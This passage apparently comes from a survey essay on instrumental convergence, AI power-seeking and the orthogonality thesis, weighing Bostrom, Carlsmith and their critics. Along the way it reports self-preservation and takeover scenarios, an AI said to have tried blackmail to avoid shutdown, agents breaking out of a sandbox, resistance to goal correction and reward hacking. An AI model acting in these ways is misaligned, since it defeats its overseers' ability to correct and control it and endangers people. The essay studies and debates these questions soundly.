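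In 2019, Bengio was fairly hopeful that researchers would solve the problem, but he has since moved closer to Russell. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues argue that self-preservation, power-seeking and self-improvement help with almost any goal. They say that adding a safety goal may not be enough, because it will probably conflict with the main goal and give the AI a reason to look for loopholes. They expect more capable systems to find more loopholes. They illustrate the problem with a story they acknowledge is apocryphal, in which a factory with a quota for the number of nails makes tiny, useless ones, then switches to huge, useless ones when the quota is changed to weight.

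### Carlsmith's version

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the argument a more careful form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He made power-seeking one step in a six-step case that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He put the chance of this at about 5%, and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

He writes that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". If we think of power as having more options, it helps in the same way as a longer menu, which makes a diner more likely to find a dish they like. Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, warns that a definition can make this point trivially true. If "power" just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then it is useful by definition. The substantive question is whether particular things, such as money, computers or influence over people, give a particular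 agent more of what it wants.

Carlsmith treats that as an empirical question, and limits his claim to AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. He also doesn't count every failure as power-seeking. If an AI running an electrical grid wrongly cuts off a town during storms, it does harm without seeking power. It would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its plans, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid. He allows that training might teach a system never to consider such plans, even when they would work. But he thinks this would be delicate to arrange, because the system would have to understand the world well enough to see the benefits of power and still consistently overlook them.

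Carlsmith's main example of real behaviour comes from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. OpenAI rewarded one team of AI agents for staying out of sight and the other for finding them. It didn't reward either team for touching the blocks and ramps, yet both learned to take control of them. The hiders blocked the entrances to their room. When the seekers used a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. The ramp was of no direct use to the hiders, but the seekers needed it. The hiders' goal therefore gave them a reason to limit what other agents could do, even though it didn't mention doing so. Carlsmith cautions that it isn't clear how much planning these agents did, and that nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing the objects.

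Critics of the argument have pointed out that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that for most people, power isn't worth the effort of getting it. Few try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and the chance of success is small, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

### When seeking power would be rational

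In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith admits that his earlier work left the idea "too amorphous". Because an agent may have some reason to seek power but much better reasons not to, he asks when seeking power would be the agent's best option overall. For that to be the case, the agent has to make plans and carry them out, and care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI with ten minutes to finish some code may not have time to break into a data centre, even if the extra computers would help.

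The agent then has to weigh four things: how good its life is if it behaves, how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get power, and how bad failure would be. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live abroad under a false name.

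Some invented values show how the choice works. Say that keeping her job is worth 4 to her, the money and life on the run are worth 10, and getting caught is worth −10. Lying and stealing cost her another 3 whether or not she succeeds. The theft is then worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) − 3 = −3,

and she stays at her desk. Now suppose she becomes a much better hacker, with a 95% chance of success. The theft is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) − 3 = 6, and she takes the money. She wants exactly what she wanted before. At these values, she turns thief once her chance of success passes 85%.

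An employer could prevent an employee from stealing by improving security, which lowers her chance of success, or by paying her more. It could also hire people who hate stealing. Carlsmith thinks that safety from AI systems will likewise depend on both what they want and what options they have, and that researchers have focused too much on extreme versions of each.

### What the argument predicts about intelligence

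Bostrom says that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would help it, other things being equal. A chess robot that doesn't know it has an off switch will not guard the switch. Greater ability also makes power easier to get, as it did for the employee. Carlsmith points out that less capable systems find it harder to get, keep and use power, so they have more reason to cooperate with people and make do with what people give them.

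Carlsmith imagines an extreme case in which an AI could take over the world easily and in many different ways. It would hardly need to worry about failure, and if it disliked violence or lying, it could probably find a route that avoided them. Even a slight preference for having taken over would then be enough to lead it to do so. He finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligent agent will be in this position, but far from certain, because other AI systems nearly as capable would already exist and people could use them to hold it back.

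On this view, intelligence can make an agent more power-seeking without changing its final goals. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine might cooperate with people while that produced the most digits, and turn against them once it expected to produce more digits without them.

But intelligence can also reduce an agent's need for power. A better coffee robot might finish so quickly that its chance of being switched off fell from 2% to 0.1%. It would then gain only 0.001 by disabling the person, a twentieth of what it gained before, so a smaller penalty would deter it. A more intelligent robot might also foresee retaliation that a less intelligent one would miss. Omohundro himself expects advanced systems to work hard to get more out of the resources they already have.

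Which effect is stronger depends largely on the goal. In a small task with a clear end, a more skilled agent soon gains little from extra power. But an agent that wants as many digits of pi as possible can always use another computer, however efficient it becomes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) similarly singles out AI systems with ambitious goals and little supervision as especially likely to seek power. If the argument is right, the link between intelligence and power-seeking should be strongest among agents with long-term, open-ended goals, in places where power is easy to gain and hard for others to take back.

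## The view that usefulness does not make pursuit likely

Some philosophers accept that power would help most agents but doubt that most agents would seek it, since something can be worth having but not worth the trouble of getting. Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence moves from what would help agents to what they will probably do, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued". Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, and Thorstad both reject this inference.

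### The cost of getting power

Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one. He values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail anyway. To predict whether an agent will seek something, we need to know what the agent would have to give up, how likely it is to fail, and what else it could do instead.

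Gallow thinks people conflate two claims when they say that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire resources: that the resources would be useful to it, which is fairly easy to show, and that it would be rational to pursue them, which is harder. He imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to develop advanced technology or hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

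Carlsmith also weighs the downsides of seeking power, but expects some of them to shrink as agents become more capable. Gallow has heard this reply in conversation and rejects it. He says a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who claims that seeking power will have only small downsides for a superintelligence is assuming something about its desires. He thinks people who believe its desires could be anything shouldn't assume that.

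This answer is only partly convincing. An agent's desires determine how much it minds losing time, but whether it needs an afternoon or forty years to make a billion dollars, and how likely it is to fail, depend on its ability. Ability also improves the alternatives, though. If Gallow could make a billion dollars in an afternoon, he could perhaps also write a very good book in one, and might prefer to do that. Greater ability makes power more attractive only if it reduces the time and risk of gaining power more than it reduces those of the agent's other options.

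### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but says he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He would refuse because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, not because of the effort or risk. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine has no such competing goals, but people have many, and an artificial agent might too.

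Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

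Someone could support Goal Realization largely by checking, goal by goal, whether money or computers would help. Supporting Goal Pursuit requires evidence about what else agents want, what they would have to give up, and what they do when they get the chance. The hide-and-seek agents that locked away a ramp provide some evidence of this kind, though from a very simple world. For Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, we would also need to know how far agents would go. Thorstad pursues money because he hopes to be paid every month, but few people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

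People often defend the catastrophic claim by arguing that developers will build misaligned agents, meaning agents with goals that people wouldn't want them to have. Thorstad replies that an agent that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned in this sense. A dangerous agent would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or have some other goal that could grow valuable enough to outweigh that concern. (The coffee robot with a task worth 100 and a penalty of 0.05 has the second problem.)

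Training sometimes produces odd goals. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, put a bucket over its head. But Thorstad says that no known case comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require, and that many involve very simple systems. He expects language models to do better because they understand what people mean. Russell imagined a superintelligence that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

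This is good evidence that the model can identify the right answer, but weaker evidence about how it would act. In a reply to critics of their work on "AI survival stories", Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention a version of Anthropic's Claude that tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. If someone had asked Claude in conversation whether blackmail was acceptable, it would presumably have said no.

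### What it means to promote a goal

Even Goal Realization is less simple than it looks. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument depends on the claim that trying to acquire extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, and asks what "promotes" means here.

The obvious answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved, as opening an umbrella makes you more likely to stay dry. This definition needs a baseline for comparison, and using doing nothing as the baseline causes a problem. In Sharadin's example, Artie has applied for a job at Princeton and will get it unless he does something gauche, such as following up on his application. Doing nothing is how he gets the job, but the definition can't count it as promoting that goal, because doing nothing can't make the job more likely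 than doing nothing does.

We might instead compare the chance of success after the action with the chance just before it. Artie gets the job and now wants tenure. There is an 88% chance that he will publish regularly, a 10% chance that he will publish sporadically and a 2% chance that he will publish nothing. These would give him a 95%, 75% and 0.1% chance of tenure. Before he chooses, his overall chance is

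0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911.

Publishing sporadically would lower this to 0.75, so by this definition it works against his getting tenure. Sharadin finds that absurd, because a few papers are far better than none.

Sharadin's solution is always to name the alternative. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Sharadin then applies this to Brett, who is more likely to get almost anything he wants if he cooks and eats people than if he eats poison. This is no reason to avoid Brett unless people and poison are the only things he can eat.

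Sharadin accepts that an agent with almost any goal does better by seeking extreme resources than by seeking none. But he says this is dangerous only if agents have to choose between those two options, which we could prevent by giving every agent a basic income. He rejects the more worrying claim that extreme resources are better than *moderate* ones for almost any goal. If he wants a stick of gum from the corner store, a million dollars is no more useful than one dollar. If he wants to be middle class, a huge fortune would get in the way.

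Some philosophers define promotion without probability, as making the world fit the goal more closely. When a sand-counting agent counts a grain, it brings the world closer to one in which it has counted them all. Acquiring a warehouse full of computers doesn't promote the goal in this sense, because it doesn't add to the count, although it may make a full count more likely. Defenders of this definition usually combine it with a probabilistic one to cover such cases, and Sharadin's demand for a named alternative then applies again.

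Bostrom's examples are mostly open-ended goals such as calculating pi, for which more resources always seem useful. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown that most goals are like this. He adds that possessing extreme resources is different from pursuing them. Pursuing them is harder than pursuing moderate resources and can fail in worse ways, so it may not be the better choice even for a machine that calculates pi.

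The stick of gum example is enough to refute the claim about "almost any goal". It is less informative about the agents that people will build, because nobody picks their goals at random. A company may well want an agent that keeps raising its profits, and no basic income would satisfy that agent. Sharadin's point about pursuit also gets weaker as agents get better at acquiring things. Under both of his answers, the danger still depends on what the agent wants, as he would agree, and on what it can do.

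### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Southan, Ward and Semler argue against one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of an agent's present goals. This is the item that would lead a machine to resist correction.

An agent whose goal is to make paperclips might abandon that goal at noon. It makes paperclips until noon and none afterward, when it no longer has a goal that requires them. It never wants paperclips while failing to do what is needed to get them, so Southan and colleagues conclude that it has not been irrational about means. It may have had good reasons to keep its goal, but that is a question about choosing ends, and the case for instrumental convergence relies only on rationality about means.

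In the LessWrong discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader suspected that this was a debate over words. The reader wrote that the agents to fear are those that want something in the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Gandhi would presumably have refused a drug that made him willing to kill, whatever we call his attitude.

Another objection in that discussion uses a formula. An AI might try to maximise

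E[Σₜ Vₜ₀(sₜ)],

where sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t, and Vₜ₀ is the value of that state according to the goals the agent has *now*. The agent adds up these values over time and takes the average over what might happen. A future without paperclips scores badly by its present goals, so it has a reason to keep them. If it scored each moment by whatever goals it would have at that moment, it would not have this reason. The objector thinks that people are roughly like the first kind of agent and that developers will probably build AI systems like that too.

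The timing problem also seems less serious when the agent can see the change coming. Suppose an agent wants paperclips and engineers plan to rewrite its goal at noon. At eleven it still wants paperclips, and locking the engineers out is a way to get more of them. Gallow, who is skeptical about most of Bostrom's list, finds some bias towards keeping one's desires even when those desires are random. But he also describes an exception, in which an agent wants to push a certain button as often as possible but pushing it replaces that desire with another, so the agent can't pursue its goal without giving it up.

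### Whether the idea predicts anything

Sasha Cooper, the critic of loose arguments from orthogonality, posts online as Arepo. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) complains that instrumental convergence has been defined so vaguely that it may not have made any meaningful predictions about the real world, and suspects that nobody can fix the definition. Arepo argues that even on the most favourable reading, the idea predicts AI behaviour much less well than a good general model should. Arepo also groups it with other sweeping predictions that people made before they had evidence, very few of which came true.

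The post criticises how people have used instrumental convergence to explain the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who believes in it can say that the agents broke in because access helped with their task. If the agents had stayed in their sandbox, the same person could have said that they weren't capable enough yet, or were waiting for a better chance. Used this way, the idea fits either outcome, so it didn't predict the break-in.

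But this is a problem with vague versions of the idea. Carlsmith's version implies that agents will seek power more often when their tasks are long and when power is easy to get, and an experiment could show that they don't. How poor the record of sweeping predictions looks depends a lot on which ones we count. Arepo, who disclaims expertise and calls the post a work in progress, bases these generalisations on a subset of the literature. Arepo's practical worry is that people give the idea too much weight when they predict an AI takeover, and that this could even cause harm by justifying warlike and nationalistic sentiment.

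### Wanting power only to some extent

The skeptics think most agents would want power only in moderation. The philosopher Rory Svarc compares such agents to countries. A country that seeks power doesn't usually wipe out its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live there.

Cappelen and colleagues sympathise with this but are less reassured. Countries also keep the peace because each fears the damage others could do to it, and such deterrence works only if they are somewhat comparable in strength. Humanity might be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. An AI with a modest desire for power might then be held back only by its modest concern for people, and the outcome would depend on whether the desire or the concern was stronger.

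Cappelen and colleagues also think that a moderate desire for power could become dangerous in a hostile environment. People might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. An agent treated this way has more to gain from power than one treated well. They therefore divide the risk into three questions: how likely an AI is to seek power and self-preservation, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen.

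If the answers were, for illustration, 50%, 40% and 20%, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4%. If a skeptic persuaded us to halve the first number, our estimate would fall to 2%, which is still high if the catastrophe is human extinction. Cappelen and colleagues need only a risk of this size, because they treat instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that alignment will succeed. Gallow and Thorstad are mainly disputing the stronger claim that we should expect catastrophe by default, so both sides could be right.

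They still disagree about how much evidence a worry needs before people act on it. Thorstad thinks the attention governments give to existential risk from AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and that multiplying three guesses doesn't provide one. But his objections show only that we can't work out the first of those numbers from the usefulness of power alone, not that it is low. Models could also pursue power that isn't useful to them. If Taylor is right that training can cause this, some will pursue power even where Gallow's calculations imply they shouldn't.

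## Whether an intelligent agent could want anything at all

Whether power is worth the effort of seeking depends on what else an agent wants. According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent of any intelligence could want more or less anything. If he is right, nobody can infer from a machine's intelligence alone that it will be kind, ambitious or easily satisfied.

The words "more or less" allow for some real exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, as Bostrom notes, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too unwieldy to use, such as one that the agent would need twenty years to check before acting on it. A desire to have as little power as possible, unlike indifference to power,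 may be another exception, since an agent that acted on it would give up the memory and computing time it needs to think.

### Hume and the Tuesday man

The thesis resembles a view of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. She can work out by reasoning that it is raining, but her desire to stay dry has to come from something other than reasoning.

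Hume also complained that writers on morality move from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining the step. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, applies this point to a machine that wants only paperclips. The machine needs to know how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan would produce the most. Both are questions of fact, so it could answer them very well without asking whether paperclips are worth making.

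Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or be highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also have a mind so alien that it contains nothing like our beliefs and desires.

The answer also depends a good deal on what "intelligence" means. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because by intelligence he means only skill at prediction and planning, and the man could still excel at both. Someone could instead define intelligence to require sensible goals. Yudkowsky replies that if a machine can build structures around stars to collect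 their energy, refusing to call it intelligent won't change what it does.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong starts with an idealised agent called AIXI, which works out the best way to collect reward in any environment. It pursues any measurable goal that someone expresses as a reward signal. No computer could run AIXI, and the versions a computer could run need absurd amounts of processing.

He then imagines giving a being with AIXI's resources a goal, such as making paperclips, and asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue that goal as well as possible. It doesn't matter that the designer could not exist, as long as the machine could.

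This step has a gap, because the best possible machine for some goal might still be rather bad at it. Armstrong fills the gap by spelling out what a critic would have to believe about at least one goal. The critic would have to believe that no training method or course of evolution could produce a capable agent with that goal, that a human society that badly wanted to build such an agent would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that the society could not even pursue the goal effectively itself. The last claim is hard to believe, since people can organise themselves to do almost anything if the pay is good. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who give us a million dollars' worth of wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special difficulty planning how to make many paperclips, so he sees no reason why a machine that simply wanted them would plan any worse.

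The paid humans want the money, not the paperclips. Armstrong suggests a way to build the same arrangement into one machine. A simple component checks for progress toward the goal and punishes a clever component if there is none. The clever component wants only to avoid punishment, but the machine as a whole pursues the goal. Armstrong proposes this for AI of about human ability. It looks fragile beyond that, because a much cleverer component might disable the checker.

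For superhuman AI, he has a better argument. Suppose people could build an "oracle", a system that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. They could connect it to a less intelligent AI and give that AI any goal they liked. The AI would ask the oracle about each possible action and choose the one that best served its goal. The combination would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Developers could train one oracle to refuse such questions, but for a critic of the thesis to be right, every possible oracle would have to refuse them.

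Armstrong thinks these arguments are strongest against the idea that all superintelligent machines would end up with one of a few goals. He quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry. He is less sure that people could build a superintelligence with *every* kind of goal, which he says his arguments don't prove.

### Possible, easy and likely

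So far the claim is only that such agents are possible. Yudkowsky also states a stronger form of the thesis, in which the agent needs no twisted or defective mind, and the only difficulty is the difficulty of the goal itself. *The Obliqueness Thesis* translates this into lengths of computer code:

length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + a constant.

If the intelligence takes 1,000 pages of code, adding a two-page goal about paperclips gives an agent of roughly 1,002 pages, and adding a 300-page goal about human flourishing gives one of roughly 1,300. Under the stronger form, then, some goals can be harder to build in than others, but being intelligent doesn't make any particular goal harder or easier to have.

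The strongest claim is that the agents people build will have goals unrelated to their intelligence. This could be false even if every combination of intelligence and goals is possible. In the earlier table of 100 agents, every combination of intelligence and power-seeking occurred, but the two were still correlated.

How likely an AI is to want what we want depends on how well developers can aim for such a mind, and we can't learn that by counting possible minds. Developers don't pick minds at random, just as cooks don't write recipes by stringing letters together at random. Some people nevertheless argue from the count. If a million bits are enough to describe a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and very few of them want what we want. Cooper quotes Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asking why anyone should expect to hit so small a target without a specific reason.

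Cooper lists several ways in which intelligence and goals might be strongly related in practice. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and building one might be about as easy as building any other kind. Alien motives might be so hard to create from scratch that people end up copying evolved minds. An AI might also be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility. Cooper does not say how likely any of these is, but says that the papers by Bostrom and Armstrong give almost no information about it.

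Armstrong says the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. Some people may need the warning. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (2026), describe an unspoken assumption that AI systems become safer and more moral as they perform better.

### Whether a clever agent would see that its goal is wrong

The assumption has some apparent support. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. Armstrong gives counterexamples, including Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician who posted bombs to strangers, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's germ warfare programme. Neither set of examples is a fair sample, and both include only humans.

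A more general version of the argument, made by philosophers, is that if some things are objectively good or bad, a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover this, just as it might discover a theorem. *Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if objective moral values exist and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt those values whether or not its designers want it to.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, breaks the argument into three assumptions: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls the combination a "tall order".

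The last assumption is a strong form of motivational internalism. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings at least a minimal motivation to act on it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Leonard Dung (2024) cites a 2020 survey of specialists in the nature of morality, in which about 65% leaned towards believing in objective moral truths and about 41% towards internalism. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% (0.65 × 0.41) would hold both. Dung thinks that people who believe in objective moral truths are more likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

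Even internalism as defined there is not enough, because a stronger motivation can outweigh a *minimal* one. In the coffee robot's case, a task worth 100 outweighed the small penalty for disabling people.

Dung has a deeper objection, which applies even if the motivation is strong. Internalists know that a professor of ethics can write excellent papers about right and wrong and feel no urge to do right. They say that the professor is using moral words without making sincere moral judgements. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would have to say that it didn't mean what it said, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

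A believer in moral truth could answer that such a machine would not understand why killing is wrong. Perhaps it wouldn't, but this would make people safer only if it also made the machine worse at something it needed, such as planning or predicting what people will do. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects a link of this kind. He cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths and suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Dung replies that an agent can reason well about morality without caring about it. That answers a claim about moral reasoning, but Railton's suggestion could be extended to caring, and only evidence about how minds learn would settle the extended claim.

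Even if a superintelligence did turn out to be moral, it might still want a great deal of power. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which the moral truth is that pleasure should be maximized. A machine that accepted this would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are unlikely to be the best design, so it would convert us too. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure.

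### Müller and Cannon on changing one's mind

Müller and Cannon (2021) don't rely on any particular theory of morality in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They object that the risk argument uses two notions of intelligence, because they think a machine intelligent enough to escape human control could also question its goals.

Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult playing chess with a young child. The adult can step back from the board, see that the point is for both of them to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. An ordinary chess program can't step back, which is why it threatens nobody. But a vastly improved Go program that thought, "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off," would have stepped back from the board too. Müller and Cannon ask why it should have that thought but never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

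Häggström replies that it could have that thought, but would have to judge it by some standard. The only standard it has is winning at Go, and the thought is false by that standard. He compares it to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent agent is less likely to accept. People could explain that they meant something else, for instance that killing everyone would cause great suffering. The program could agree and still carry on, because it doesn't care about suffering.

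A paperclip maximiser might change its goal if doing so would lead to more paperclips. Häggström imagines one captured by a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The stronger AI offers to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the captive adopts its goal, and threatens to destroy the captive and every paperclip it finds if the captive refuses. The captive therefore changes its goal.

This is a good reply for an agent with one fixed goal that it uses to judge everything, including proposals to change that goal. Häggström admits that it is slightly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent could have such a goal. People don't seem to have one, since we change our minds about what matters. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what we really want. Dung suggests that our final goals may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers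 can override the drive for food, however.

An AI that learned from human writing may be confused in the same way, with many loosely held values and no single standard for judging between them. Reflection could then change what it wants, for better or worse. It might give up an obsession with paperclips, or it might give up its reluctance to take control from people.

Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. Carlsmith's argument for worrying about power-seeking requires an agent that makes long plans and understands what power would let it do. If such an agent can exist without being able to question its final goal, Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument.

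### Goals that change as an agent learns

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent thinks. The goal can settle at almost any point if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one if all intelligent agents are drawn to moral truth. The number of stable points could also be somewhere in between, in which case designers would have to start the agent near a good one.

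Jessica Taylor defends such an intermediate view. She thinks intelligence tends to change what an agent wants without leading every agent to the same goal. She calls values "oblique" to intelligence, meaning that they are neither independent of it nor fixed by it.

One of Taylor's arguments concerns the concepts in which an agent expresses its goals. *A semiotic critique of the orthogonality thesis* gives a simple example, in which an AI in a virtual world wants some cheese. A less intelligent system sees the cheese as just a shape and a colour. A more intelligent one understands that it is a digital asset, and its idea of the goal becomes far more elaborate. Taylor argues that even paperclips may be a natural goal only for agents of about human intelligence. A less intelligent agent might not have the concept, and a much more intelligent one that thinks in terms of fundamental physics might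 find "paperclip" an arbitrary and awkward category.

A defender of the thesis can say that the agent still wants the same thing and merely describes it better. We didn't stop wanting water when chemists discovered that it was H₂O. That reply works for water, but in other cases the new description leaves the agent to choose what its goal covers. If an agent wants to protect a person and then learns that it could make an exact digital copy, its old goal may not tell it whether the copy counts as that person. Taylor has seen no satisfactory general method for translating goals from old concepts into new ones.

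Taylor also argues that behaviour doesn't show where beliefs end and values begin. Suppose Ann thinks her house has a 1% chance of burning down and counts the loss as 200, while Ben thinks the chance is 2% and counts the loss as 100. Both have an expected loss of 2 (0.01 × 200 and 0.02 × 100), so they will pay the same for insurance. Taylor doubts that intelligence can change beliefs without changing values if beliefs can stand in for values like this. But we could tell Ann and Ben apart by showing them fire statistics that put the risk at 1%. Ben would lower his estimate and pay less than Ann, which suggests that his values were separate from his beliefs all along. Taylor considers this one of her weaker arguments.

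She guesses that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees away from the position where all intelligent agents agree, though she adds that it is unclear what question this answers. The researcher Wei Dai commented that aligning AI with human values matters as much as ever if superintelligent agents can still end up with different values, only some of them close to ours. Obliqueness is therefore not very reassuring. But if it is true, some goals would fit an intelligent mind more naturally than others, which counts against the stronger form of the thesis.

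Heylighen objects more broadly that Bostrom assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. What an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence always comes with values. This is plausible for animals, but Dung points out that developers can keep the same learning method and change the reward, and the system will get good at almost anything they choose. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly because that earned points. A system may not end up wanting exactly what its trainers rewarded, as the agent that collected useless keys showed, but this widens the range of possible goals.

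Dung leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks no matter which reward it was trained on. If only certain kinds of training can produce this ability, highly capable agents might end up with similar goals. For example, they might all learn to value resources.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post that builds on the philosopher Nick Land, accepts that values shift as agents become more intelligent and adds that they shift in a particular direction. On this view, drives such as self-preservation and acquiring resources are more than tools for reaching arbitrary goals. If that is right, intelligence itself would tend to bring a desire for much of what makes up power.

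Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser is a good test of Land's conclusion. The maximiser can see that science and resources would eventually let it make more paperclips, so it will pursue them as skilfully as an agent that values them for their own sake. Competition would eliminate agents that neglect resources, but it would be unlikely to eliminate this one until it starts using some of its resources to make paperclips. A rival that reinvests everything would then outgrow it. Land's conclusion is therefore most plausible where competition is fierce and never ends.

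### What the thesis allows an agent to want

Under the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent machine could want only to prove a particular theorem and then stop, or it could want to rule the world for its own sake. Tarsney gives the thesis a modest role in the argument about power. Making an agent very good at finding means to its ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare, or that it will either dislike or desire power in itself.

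The thesis is therefore as useful to LeCun as it is to Bostrom. LeCun's claim that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate is close to a special case of it, and his plan to give assistants a drive to submit would fail if becoming intelligent forced a machine to want control. Yudkowsky likewise uses the thesis to argue both that people can build a nice AI and that, if they get it wrong, the AI won't decide to be nice anyway. LeCun and Bostrom disagree about how reliably engineers will give AIs the goals they intend, and about how often an agent that wants something other than power will seek power to get it.

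## What power is when the agent is not human

Before asking whether a machine will seek power, we need to know what it would mean for a machine to have it. Social theorists have argued about how to define power for a century, nearly always with people in mind. Whether a machine can have power depends on which definition we use, because each assumes something different about the agent, such as an intention, a will or a relationship with other people.

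Consider four machines:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below 19 °C and off when it reaches 21 °C.
- A recommender system picks the next video for each of a website's hundred million users. Its developers trained it to keep people watching.
- A language-model agent does the purchasing for a furniture company. It has the company's email account and bank login, and its instructions let it spend up to £20,000 per order.
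- A group of agents does the accounts at a larger firm. One can register new suppliers, another can approve invoices and a third can pay them. None of them could send money to an invented supplier alone, but the three could do it together.

### Five definitions

In *Power* (1938), the philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". An agent needs intentions to have power in this sense, but the effects can be anything from a painting to a war. Russell thought power came in amounts, though he couldn't always compare them. He imagined two artists who both want to paint good pictures and become rich. If one only paints good pictures and the other only gets rich, Russell saw no way to tell which has more power. Machines are even harder to compare because they may not share goals, as when one wants to make paperclips and another wants to win chess games.

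In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defines power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whether through strength, money, charm or any other means. This definition requires a will and someone who might resist, so a hermit has no power in Weber's sense.

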